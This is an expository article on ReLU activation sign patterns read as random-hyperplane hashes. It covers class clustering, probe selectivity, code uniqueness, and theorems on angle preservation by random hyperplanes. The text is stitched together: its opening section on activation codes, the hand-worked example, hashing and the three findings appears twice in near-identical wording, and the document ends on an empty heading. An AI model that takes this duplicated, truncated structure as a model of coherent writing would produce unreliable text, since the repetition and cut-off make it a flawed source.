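# Sign Patterns of Neural Activations as Random-Hyperplane Hashes

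## Activation codes and two readings of them

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds another number, its bias. The total is called the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a nonlinearity to the preactivation. One of the simplest nonlinearities, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

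A ReLU neuron is on when its preactivation is positive, which lets the signal pass, and off otherwise. This on/off state is the neuron's gate. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives a string of bits, the sign code of the input. The code records only whether each preactivation is positive, so 0.01 and 400 both become 1. Even so, in a trained image classifier, the codes of two cats tend to agree in more places than the codes of a cat and a lorry. Training may have placed the boundaries between on and off so that they separate different kinds of object. Or the signs of almost any large collection of weighted sums might show the same pattern because of geometry alone.

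### A code worked out by hand

Take a layer of three neurons, A, B and C, which receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The weights and biases below are arbitrary.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: x₁ − x₂ | B: x₁ + x₂ − 3 | C: 2x₂ − x₁ | Sign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 110 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 2 | −2 | 110 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 1 | 5 | 011 |

Neuron A's preactivation is zero along the line x₁ = x₂, positive on one side and negative on the other. With three inputs the zero set would be a plane, and with more it would be a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. The weights determine the hyperplane's orientation, and the bias shifts it away from the origin. Each bit of the code records which side of one hyperplane the input is on. The three lines here divide the plane into seven regions, so one of the eight possible codes, 010, never occurs.

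Inside the piece with code 110, the layer's output is (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 3, 0). This is an affine map, meaning it only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The formula changes across each of the lines. A deep ReLU network also computes one affine map when every gate in every layer is fixed. The inputs that share one code across the whole network form a linear region, also called a polytope, which is identified by its code. The codes of neighboring regions usually differ in one bit, meaning that one neuron is on in one region and off in the other.

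Activation patterns are called submasks in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014), neural codes in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021), and activation codes in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021). Some of these codes cover the whole network and others a single layer, which matters when comparing results.

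Comparing inputs requires one distance measure for codes and another for the continuous vectors behind them. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number, or fraction, of bits that differ. It is 0 for the first two rows of the table and 2 out of 3 bits for the first and last rows. For vectors, we use the angle between them, whose cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the two lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (4, 1) are about 4 degrees apart, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 53 degrees apart. In this small example, which involves no training, the smaller angle goes with the smaller Hamming distance.

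### Hashes that keep neighbours together

Computer scientists build codes like these on purpose. A hash function maps an item to a short code, and two items collide if they receive the same code. An ordinary hash function makes collisions rare, while a locality-sensitive one makes similar items collide more often than dissimilar ones. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2014) give the exact condition in *Hashing for Similarity Search*. A family of hash functions is (R, cR, P₁, P₂)-sensitive, with c > 1 and P₁ > P₂, if, for a function chosen at random from the family, two items within distance R of each other collide with probability at least P₁, and two items at distance cR or more collide with probability at most P₂.

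The random-hyperplane hash, or SimHash, is the member of this family that resembles a ReLU layer. It projects an item's vector onto a random direction, keeps only the sign, and repeats this with a new direction for each bit of the code. The chance that a bit differs between two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so the Hamming distance between their codes estimates that angle. L hyperplanes give at most 2^L possible codes. The method needs no data or labels. Wang and colleagues report that Google has used it to find near-duplicate web pages, and *HASTE* (2026) uses it to find similar vectors inside pre-trained image networks, which reduces the networks' computation without retraining.

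Like a random-hyperplane hash, a ReLU layer takes weighted sums, and its gates depend only on the signs of those sums. But its weights are trained rather than random, and its biases move the hyperplanes off the origin. Most of the argument is about how much these differences matter.

### Three findings in need of an explanation

Class clustering is the most visible of these properties. Srivastava and colleagues and He and colleagues both observed that, in trained networks, inputs from the same class have codes that lie closer together than those of inputs from different classes.

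Probe accuracy is also high. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, without changing the network, to test whether some property can be read from them. A linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work, computes a weighted sum of the activations. On a sign code, this is the sum of the weights for the neurons that are on. If the sum predicts the class of inputs outside the probe's training data, the class can be read from the code.

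Calling a property readable is a weaker claim than it sounds. *Excess Separability* (2026), which sums up a decade of argument about probes, notes that an expressive enough probe recovers any property computable from the input, so a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control. The usual control, due to Hewitt and Liang (2019), trains the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, so a probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 40 per cent on the random one has a selectivity of 55 points. Selectivity guards against a probe that has merely memorised its labels, but it does not rule out the possibility at issue here, which is that the class structure was already in the pixels and the layer preserved it.

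The remaining finding is that nearly every input gets a code of its own. He and colleagues measure this with a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n for n examples that fall into m regions, which is zero when no two examples share a region. They found it close to zero in almost every trained network they tried. This is not very surprising, because a hundred neurons allow about 10³⁰ codes and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images. The ratio was also almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST, and they conclude that distinct codes alone are not enough to call a code good. The other two findings are harder to dismiss.

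## Activation codes and two readings of them

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, its bias. The total is called the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a nonlinearity to the preactivation. One of the simplest, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive preactivation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples.

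A ReLU neuron is on when its preactivation is positive, which lets the signal through, and off otherwise, which blocks it. This on/off state is the neuron's gate. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives a string of bits called the sign code of the input. The code discards the size of the preactivations (0.01 and 400 both become 1), but in a trained image classifier the codes of two cats still tend to agree in more places than the codes of a cat and a lorry. Training may have put the boundaries between on and off where one kind of thing ends and another begins. Another possibility is that geometry alone would produce this pattern in the signs of almost any large collection of weighted sums.

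### A code worked out by hand

Take a layer of three neurons, A, B and C, which receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The weights and biases below are arbitrary.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: x₁ − x₂ | B: x₁ + x₂ − 3 | C: 2x₂ − x₁ | Sign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 110 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 2 | −2 | 110 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 1 | 5 | 011 |

Neuron A's preactivation is zero along the line x₁ = x₂, positive on one side and negative on the other. With three inputs, the zero set would be a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The weights set the hyperplane's orientation, and the bias shifts it away from the origin. Each bit of the code records which side of one hyperplane the input is on. The three lines here divide the plane into seven regions, so one of the eight possible codes, 010, never occurs.

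Inside the piece with code 110, the layer's output is (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 3, 0). This is a single affine map, which only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The formula changes across each line. A deep ReLU network is also a single affine map when every neuron in every layer is fixed as on or off. The set of inputs that share one code across the network is called a linear region, or polytope, and the code identifies the region. The codes of two regions that share a boundary usually differ by one bit, meaning that one neuron is on in one region and off in the other.

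The literature uses several names for the same object. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) call it a submask in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) call it a neural code in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) calls it an activation code. Some of these codes cover the whole network and others a single layer, which matters when comparing results.

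Comparing inputs requires one measure of distance for codes and another for the continuous vectors behind them. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number or fraction of bits in which they differ. It is 0 for the first two rows of the table and 2 of 3 for the first and last. For vectors, the measure here is the angle between them at the origin. Its cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (4, 1) are about 4 degrees apart, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 53 degrees apart. In this example, which involves no training, the smaller angle goes with the smaller Hamming distance.

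### Hashes that keep neighbours together

Computer scientists deliberately build codes like these with hash functions, which map items to short codes. Two items collide when they receive the same code. An ordinary hash function scatters items so that they rarely collide, while a locality-sensitive one makes similar items collide more often than dissimilar ones. *Hashing for Similarity Search* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2014) defines a family of hash functions as (R, cR, P₁, P₂)-sensitive, with c greater than 1 and P₁ greater than P₂, if two items within distance R of each other collide with probability at least P₁, and two items at distance cR or more collide with probability at most P₂. These probabilities refer to the random choice of a function from the family.

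The random-hyperplane hash, or SimHash, is the locality-sensitive hash that most resembles a ReLU layer. For each bit of the code, it projects the item's vector onto a random direction and keeps only the sign. The chance that a bit differs between two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so the Hamming distance between their codes estimates that angle. The method needs no data or labels. Wang and colleagues report that Google has used it to find near-duplicate web pages, and *HASTE* (2026) uses it to find similar vectors inside pre-trained image networks and so reduce their computation without retraining.

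Like a random-hyperplane hash, a ReLU layer takes weighted sums of its input, and its gates depend only on the signs of those sums. But the layer's weights are trained rather than random, and its biases shift the hyperplanes away from the origin.

### Three findings in need of an explanation

Class clustering is the most visible of them. Srivastava and colleagues and He and colleagues both observed that, in trained networks, codes of inputs from the same class lie closer together than codes of inputs from different classes.

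High probe accuracy on new inputs means that the class of an input can be read from its code. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers, without changing the network, to test whether they can be used to predict some property of the input. A linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces to Alain and Bengio (2016), multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. On a sign code, this means adding the weights of the neurons that are on.

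*Excess Separability* (2026), reviewing earlier work on probes, notes that an expressive enough probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control trains the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, so 95 per cent and 40 per cent give a selectivity of 55 points. Selectivity guards against a probe that has merely memorised, but it does not rule out the possibility at issue here, that the class structure was already in the pixels and passed through the layer intact.

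Finally, nearly every input gets a code of its own. To measure this, He and colleagues use a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of examples and m is the number of regions they fall into. A ratio of zero means that no two examples share a region, and the ratio was close to zero in almost every trained network they tried. This is unsurprising, because a hundred neurons allow about 10³⁰ codes, and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. The ratio was almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST as well, so distinct codes alone are almost no evidence that the codes carry meaning, and the other two findings are stronger evidence.

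### The semantic reading and the deflationary reading

On the semantic reading, training placed the hyperplanes between inputs that differ in meaning. Each training step moves the weights to reduce errors on the labels, and a neuron whose hyperplane separates cats from lorries makes classification easier for later layers. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) treats every ReLU neuron as a small binary classifier, and reports that in deeper layers most samples of a class share the same code. *ReLU Code Space* (2020) claims that binarised codes contain "the essence of information for discrimination". The gates also select the affine map that the network applies. Srivastava and colleagues describe a trained network as a large set of linear subnetworks, in which similar inputs switch on similar subnetworks. If so, a code records how the network processed an input.

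Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, similarly reduced eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, to on/off bits. (GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of the ReLU, so "on" here means an output above 0.1.) One pattern, with a single neuron on and seven off, was 41 times as common among words that the layer processed slightly nonlinearly as among words for which a linear map would have sufficed. These words were mostly ones like "a", "the" and "is", so the pattern seems to reflect grammar. However, this result comes from one small model, and Balogh concedes that the clean switching structure reported for this layer does not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

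On the deflationary reading, the hyperplanes need not have any meaning, because almost any hyperplanes would give these results. At a given layer, activations from the same class already point in roughly similar directions. The signs of many projections preserve angles however the projections were chosen, provided they are spread widely enough. The codes therefore cluster by class, a probe on the codes does about as well as the angles allow, and with enough bits nearly every input gets its own code.

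Wang and colleagues divide hash functions into those that ignore the data, such as SimHash, and those that a designer fits to the data and its labels, an approach they call learning to hash. They say that ignoring the data limits how well a hash performs, and that researchers developed learned hashes to overcome this limit. The semantic reading puts a trained layer in the fitted group, while the deflationary reading treats it like SimHash. If trained hyperplanes do follow meanings, they should therefore beat random ones at the same number of bits.

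### Two claims inside the deflationary reading

The deflationary reading conflates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The code-level claim is that sign codes carry no class information beyond what is in the angles between the underlying continuous activations. The training-level claim is that those angles come from the inputs and the architecture, not from training.

A toy example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, brightness and shape, and its class depends only on shape. The round inputs are (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and the square inputs are (5, −1) and (−5, −1). Brightness largely determines the angles between inputs because its values are larger in magnitude. The two bright inputs are therefore 23 degrees apart although they belong to different classes, while the two round inputs are 157 degrees apart.

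Suppose first that training produces a layer that divides brightness by 50 (with no ReLU, for simplicity), and that a random-hyperplane hash follows it. The round inputs become (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), which are 11 degrees apart, and every round input is at least 168 degrees from every square one. On average, the codes differ in about 6 per cent of their bits within a class and at least 93 per cent between classes, so they cluster strongly by class. The code-level claim is true here because the random signs only reflect the angles between the hash's inputs, but the training-level claim is false because training produced those angles.

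Without that first layer, training can act on the hash instead, turning every hyperplane until it lies along the line where shape equals zero. The two round inputs then get identical codes, while the two bright inputs, 23 degrees apart, get codes that differ in every bit. The training-level claim is true because the angles come directly from the inputs, but the code-level claim is false because the codes group the inputs by class, while the angles group them by brightness.

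A code is computable from the activations, so it cannot contain information that is absent from them. The code-level claim is about what comparing the activations by angle would find. The verdict also depends on where one measures the angles. In the second case, the activations were the vectors that entered the layer. If one instead measures the angles between preactivations, after the trained weights have acted, the angles already separate round from square, the signs add nothing, and the training-level claim is the one that fails. An experiment tests neither claim unless the experimenters specify which vectors they compared.

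### What hangs on the difference

Anyone who wants to explain a network by its codes needs the code-level claim to be at least partly false. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, labels each linear region of a small classifier with the class the network outputs there. If signs only reflect angles, similarity between region codes gives no evidence about concepts that the activations wouldn't give with less computation and less loss of information. If the training-level claim also holds, a catalogue of code clusters describes the dataset and would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing.

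The training-level claim matters more for flagging unusual inputs, because a detector that relies on inherited geometry can work well but will flag unusual pixels, which are often not what its operator cares about. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, group training inputs by the Hamming distance between their codes, record the range of internal values within each group, and count how many of a new input's values fall outside those ranges. For convolutional image networks, they replace each bit with the fraction of image positions at which a channel is on. According to the paper, early layers mostly reflect distances in the raw input, and later layers increasingly reflect the function the network has learned.

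Their tests partly support this. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that an unusual input gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. Using four earlier layers along with the penultimate layer, rather than the penultimate layer alone, raised AUROC for grossly different images, such as digits and textures, from 92.5 to 95.5 per cent on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a network trained on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the same change lowered AUROC from 79.6 to 76.2 per cent for images that resemble the training photographs but show other kinds of object. It is less clear whether the bits themselves helped. Grouping the training inputs by continuous penultimate-layer values instead of on/off fractions lowered AUROC for grossly different images by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it for similar-looking images by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100.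 Both comparisons used the default of two earlier layers.

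## Theory: what the signs of random projections preserve

The deflationary reading rests on the formula behind the random-hyperplane hash. Two vectors at an angle of θ radians get different bits with probability θ/π. Goemans and Williamson proved this in 1995 as part of a method for splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. The method gives each node a vector, pushes the vectors of linked nodes apart, and then separates the vectors with a random hyperplane. The formula allowed them to show that the resulting split achieves, on average, at least 0.878 of the best possible weight. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, pointed out that the side of the hyperplane on which a vector falls also works as a one-bit hash.

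### One hyperplane and two vectors

Charikar chooses a hyperplane by drawing a random vector r whose coordinates are independent samples from a normal distribution with mean zero. The hyperplane is the set of points perpendicular to r. A vector u gets the bit 1 if r·u, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. In effect, r is the weight vector of a random neuron with no bias.

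Now take two vectors u and v at an angle θ. Only the part of r in the plane spanned by u and v affects r·u and r·v, because the rest of r is perpendicular to both. Normal samples have no preferred direction, so this part of r is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle in the plane. Vector u gets the bit 1 when this part of r points within 90 degrees of u, which covers half the circle, and v gets the bit 1 on the half centred on v. The second half-circle is the first one rotated by θ, so each contains an arc of length θ that the other lacks. The bits differ exactly on these two arcs, which make up 2θ of the full 2π, so they differ with probability θ/π.

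Two vectors 60 degrees apart thus differ in a given bit with probability 1/3. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the inputs 53 degrees apart in the hand-worked example, the probability is about 30 per cent. Length doesn't matter, because making a vector 400 times longer doesn't change the sign of r·u.

Charikar's paper gives a reason why the angle appears here instead of its cosine, the more common measure of similarity: no hash can have a collision probability equal to the cosine. Charikar shows that if a hash makes items collide with probability equal to some similarity score, then one minus that score must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Angles satisfy this inequality, but one minus the cosine does not. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, it gives a distance of 0.29 between each vector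 and the next, but a distance of 1 between the first and the last.

### Many hyperplanes

With m independent random hyperplanes, each bit differs between the two vectors with probability p = θ/π, independently of the other bits. The number of differing bits has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). The Hamming fraction is this number divided by m, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m. Multiplying the fraction by 180 gives an estimate of the angle in degrees. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, the standard deviation of this estimate is 27 degrees with 10 bits, 8.5 degrees with 100 and 2.7 degrees with 1,000.

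More generally, the probability of any particular table of codes for a whole dataset depends only on the angles between its inputs. The projections of all the inputs onto one random r follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, which is determined by its variances and correlations. The variances come from the lengths of the inputs, which do not affect signs, and the correlations are the cosines of the angles. Anything computed from the codes, such as a clustering score, a probe's accuracy or a count of collisions, therefore reflects the angles and the random choice of projections. For a true random-hyperplane hash, the code-level claim holds by construction, but the training-level claim remains open because the formula takes the angles as given.

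### How a gap in angle becomes class clustering

Suppose two images of the same class are typically 40 degrees apart and two images of different classes 60 degrees apart. The expected Hamming fractions are then 0.222 and 0.333. The smaller the noise is relative to this gap of 0.111, the more often the same-class pair will have the closer codes.

If we treat the two distances as independent and approximately normal, their difference has a standard deviation of √((0.173 + 0.222)/m), or 0.629/√m. With 10 bits that is 0.199, so the gap is 0.56 standard deviations and the same-class pair has the closer code about 71 per cent of the time. Ties are common with so few bits, and each counts as half a success in this approximation. With 100 bits the gap is 1.77 standard deviations, and that share rises to about 96 per cent. With 1,000 bits the gap is 5.6 standard deviations, and the order almost never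 reverses.

In a real network, the same neurons produce both distances, so the distances are not independent. Take an image x, another image y of the same class and an image z of a different class. A hyperplane changes the comparison only if it separates y alone or z alone from the other two images. Otherwise, it adds the same amount to both distances. If y and z are also 60 degrees apart, the standard deviation of the difference between the distances falls to 0.567/√m. The success rate is then about 73 per cent with 10 bits and 97.5 per cent with 100, slightly higher than the rates calculated by assuming independence.

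The number of bits needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two typical angles. If the angles were 58 and 60 degrees, a code would need about 11,000 bits to reach the 96 per cent that a 100-bit code reaches at 40 and 60 degrees. Any gap will show up clearly in a long enough code, and a code over a whole modern network can have millions of bits, so strong clustering in long codes may come from classes that barely differ in angle.

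### Probes as kernel methods

Probes are easier to analyze if each bit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. This only rescales a linear probe's weights and shifts its constant term, so it does not change what the probe can separate. The product of the corresponding bits of two vectors is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. Its expected value is (1 − θ/π) − θ/π = 1 − 2θ/π, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for opposite vectors. Over a long code, the average product is close to this value. At 60 degrees and 1,000 bits, it is typically within 0.03 of one third.

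Each step of ordinary gradient training adds multiples of the training codes to a linear probe's weights, so if the weights start at zero, they are always a linear combination of those codes. The probe's score for a new input is then the sum of its code's overlaps with the training codes, each multiplied by that training code's coefficient. On a long code, the overlap per bit is about 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs, so the score depends on the new input only through its angles to the training inputs.

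Classifiers of this kind are kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method classifies a new input by a vote of the training examples, weighted by their similarity to it. *To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) concludes that training a linear classifier on infinitely many random on/off neurons is also equivalent to training a kernel machine, with the arc-cosine kernel of order zero, due to Cho and Saul. *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) gives this kernel as 1 − θ/π, which is also Charikar's probability that two bits agree. If each bit is 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1, so its expected value is half the probability of agreement, (π − θ)/(2π). *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) derives that value from the overlap of the two half-circles.

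A linear probe on the continuous vectors is also a kernel method, but its kernel is the inner product, ‖x‖‖y‖cos θ. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) notes that the arc-cosine kernels depend on the angle differently. At small angles, the codes' kernel, 1 − 2θ/π, falls much faster than the cosine; at 10 degrees it is 0.889, while the cosine is 0.985. A probe on the codes can therefore be more sensitive to small differences in direction than a linear probe on the vectors.

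For example, suppose four vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with the first and third in class A and the second and fourth in class B. No straight line separates the classes, so every linear probe on the vectors fails. If we hash the vectors with 100 random hyperplanes, about a sixth of the hyperplanes fall in each 30-degree gap, and each of those flips its bit exactly once between 0 and 90 degrees. A linear probe can use the bits from each gap as a step up or down and so fit the pattern A, B, A, B exactly. It does better on the codes than on the vectors even though the codes contain nothing beyond the angles. Finding such an advantage in a real network therefore doesn't show that the code-level claim is false. A fair comparison would use a kernel probe based on angles for the continuous vectors.

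### Why almost every input has its own code

Two inputs at angle θ share a code only if none of the m hyperplanes separates them, which happens with probability (1 − θ/π)^m. A set of 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set, has about 1.8 billion pairs. If every pair were 60 degrees apart, each would collide under a 40-bit code with probability (2/3)⁴⁰, or roughly 9 in 100 million, so we would expect about 160 colliding pairs. With 100 bits the expected number falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so every image would almost certainly have its own code.

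Real datasets contain pairs much closer than 60 degrees, and these account for most of the collisions. Two near-duplicates 5 degrees apart have identical 100-bit codes about 6 per cent of the time, so around 600 of 10,000 such pairs would collide. At 1,000 bits, the chance for each pair falls below one in a trillion. Even without training, then, a hidden layer of ordinary width gives distinct codes to all but almost identical images. This fits the result from He and colleagues, who found that almost no inputs shared a code in an untrained network.

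Designers of hash tables use the same formula to choose the number of bits. *ZK-Value* (2026), a system for estimating the value of individual data items, joins several bits into one label because a single bit is too coarse. It keeps several tables so that similar items have more than one chance to share a label. Too many distinct codes would be a problem for a designer who wants similar items to share a code.

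Collisions depend on the smallest angles between points in a set, and these depend on how many dimensions the points can spread across. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) simulated the use of random hyperplanes to give 32 classes distinct codes. Adding hyperplanes reduced the chance that any classes shared a code much more slowly in two dimensions, where 32 points are necessarily close together, than in four, six or eight. In high dimensions, randomly placed points are nearly at right angles, so each of the 496 pairs collides with probability about (1/2)^N for N hyperplanes. The chance that any pair collides is at most 496 times that, which is below 1 per cent with 16 hyperplanes.

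The formula can also hold approximately without normally distributed weights. *Faster and Space Efficient Indexing for Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2025) replaces the normal projections with ones that require less computation and recovers (1 − θ/π)^m in the limit of high dimension, provided the code is short compared with the number of dimensions. The two projected values approach a joint normal distribution as the dimension grows, so the rest of the argument is unchanged.

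### From one pair to every pair

With enough bits, a code for a finite dataset is very likely to represent every pair accurately, not just most of them. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Binary Embeddings of Arbitrary Sets* (Oymak and Recht, 2015) starts from the standard result on coin tosses that, for a given pair, the probability of the Hamming fraction differing from θ/π by more than δ shrinks like exp(−2δ²m). Adding this probability over all pairs gives an upper bound on the chance that any pair has an error above δ. For 60,000 images and an error of at most 0.05, or 9 degrees, about 5,300 bits are enough to get all 1.8 billion pairs right with 99 per cent probability. Doubling the number of images would add fewer than 300 bits, because the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images.

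Counting pairs doesn't work for an infinite set, such as all possible photographs of cats. The infinite case matters if someone chooses the images after seeing the hyperplanes, for instance by searching for two similar images with very different codes. A guarantee for every pair in the set covers that search, unlike a guarantee for images fixed in advance.

Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, proved a guarantee of this second kind. They take a set K of vectors of length 1 and cut it into cells with m random hyperplanes. The cutting is a δ-uniform tessellation if, for every pair of points in K, the fraction of hyperplanes that separate them is within δ of their angle divided by π. Their theorem states that this holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cδ²m) whenever

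m ≥ C·δ⁻⁶·w(K)²,

where c and C are fixed constants and w(K), the Gaussian mean width, measures the size of K.

Hamming distance is discontinuous, so two points can be arbitrarily close and still have a hyperplane between them. Plan and Vershynin explain that this breaks the last step of the obvious proof, which would choose a finite grid of points in K, handle the grid by counting pairs, and then argue that every other point behaves like its nearest grid point. They first prove a version of the result with sums of absolute values, which change smoothly as a point moves, and then take the harder step from those sums to signs.

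If two inputs share a code, no hyperplane separates them, so their Hamming distance is zero and their angle divided by π is at most δ. Every cell is therefore small in angle. It is also small in Euclidean distance, because the two measures stay within a constant factor of each other for vectors of length 1, as *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) sets out. This gives a lower bound on the number of hyperplanes, m. There are at most 2^m codes, and each covers only a small patch of K, so m must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of such patches needed to cover K.

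### What mean width measures

The width of a set K in a given direction is the gap between the two hyperplanes perpendicular to that direction that touch K from opposite sides. The Gaussian mean width averages this gap over random directions and multiplies it by roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. Formally, it is the expected value of the largest g·(x − y) over all x and y in K, where the coordinates of g are independent standard normal samples. Plan and Vershynin instead use the expected largest absolute value of g·x over all x in K, which differs from this by at most a constant factor when K is symmetric about the origin.

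The unit sphere in n dimensions has width 2 in every direction, so its mean width is about 2√n, or 56 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A segment of length 2 has a mean width of about 1.6 in any number of dimensions, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to it. A finite set of N vectors of length 1 has a mean width of at most 2√(2 ln N), which is 9.4 for 60,000 images. Plan and Vershynin call the square of the mean width the effective dimension, because it is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary.

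If K consists of L clusters, each normally distributed over k dimensions, its mean width grows only as √(k + log L). The width does not depend on the number of pixels, and extra clusters add very little to it, which is why the theorem is relevant to images.

### The theorem applied to one random layer

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, carried the result over to neural networks. Their Theorem 1 concerns a layer with m neurons, independent normal weights and no biases, which receives vectors of length 1 from a set K. The activation function may be a ReLU or any similar function that is linear on one stretch and flat outside it. If one takes the sign of each output, counting zero as off, then with high probability the Hamming fraction between any two inputs in K is within δ of their angle divided by π, where

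δ ≤ C·m^(−1/6)·ω(K)^(1/3).

This is Plan and Vershynin's inequality solved for the error. Giryes and colleagues conclude that a layer followed by the sign function acts as locality-sensitive hashing.

The exponent makes the bound very weak, since halving the error takes 64 times as many neurons. The constant C is unknown, but if it were 1, a layer of 1,000 neurons would be guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 on the 60,000 images with mean width 9.4, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.05 would take more than five billion neurons, whereas counting pairs gave a requirement of 5,300 bits for the same images and error. The theorem is useful because it holds for infinite sets, but for a fixed dataset the coin-toss calculation describes a random layer much better.

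Oymak and Recht later replaced δ⁻⁶ with δ⁻⁴ for arbitrary sets, so halving the error takes 16 times as many hyperplanes. For some well-behaved sets, including the unit vectors of a d-dimensional subspace, they proved δ⁻², the rate the coin-toss calculation gives for finite sets. They point out that preserving angles with signs then takes about as many projections as preserving distances with unrounded values. If a layer's activations lie near a subspace of modest dimension, reducing them to bits loses little geometric accuracy.

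Plan and Vershynin had conjectured that δ⁻² is the right rate in general. Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk (2022), in *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations*, studied the same question for hyperplanes shifted off the origin by random amounts, so that the Hamming fraction can track ordinary distance rather than only angle. They found that the conjecture is false in that setting and constructed a set for which the number of hyperplanes must grow as δ⁻³.

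The same paper shows a lower bound that is more directly relevant to learned codes. Suppose a random method, with or without hyperplanes, encodes each vector as m bits, and for any given set of N points, these codes let us recover the product x·y of every pair to within δ with high probability. Then m must be at least a constant times log(N)/δ². Random hyperplanes already achieve this rate for vectors of length 1, so a different data-independent code could improve on them only by a constant factor. A trained layer that beats random hyperplanes by a wide margin must be using information about the particular data, or preserving something other than angles.

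### Angles without class structure

In all of these results, a code reflects class structure only if the angles between inputs do. In the earlier example of brightness and shape, a random-hyperplane hash of the raw inputs gives the two round inputs codes that differ in about 87 per cent of their bits, while the codes of the two bright inputs differ in about 13 per cent. A longer code only approximates the same angles more closely, so it does not improve a clustering score based on shape.

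Giryes and colleagues say they need to assume that different classes lie at large angles to each other, an assumption they describe as common in the literature. They add that if an image makes the same angle with a member of its own class and with a member of another, a random network distorts both distances by about the same amount. Their counterexample is a pair of concentric spheres, each forming one class. Here the class depends only on a point's length, which doesn't affect which side of a hyperplane through the origin the point is on. They consider such cases rare in real signals, since making an image brighter or a sound louder seldom changes what it is. That seems fair for photographs, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't prove.

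The probabilities in all these theorems also come from drawing the hyperplanes independently of the data. An untrained network meets this condition because its weights are generated randomly before it receives any images. Training changes the weights in response to the images and their labels, so the hyperplanes are no longer independent of the data and the theorems no longer apply. A trained layer may still preserve angles well, but this has to be measured. The formula may also fail for a trained layer because of biases and uneven weights.

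Theorem 1 also covers only one layer. It compares the angles between inputs with the Hamming distances between their sign patterns, but the next layer of a real network receives the ReLU outputs rather than the signs. The angles between those outputs differ from the angles between the original inputs. Giryes and colleagues say that the theorem cannot be applied layer after layer, and they use separate results to describe how a ReLU changes angles and distances.

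## Theory: where network layers depart from the ideal hash

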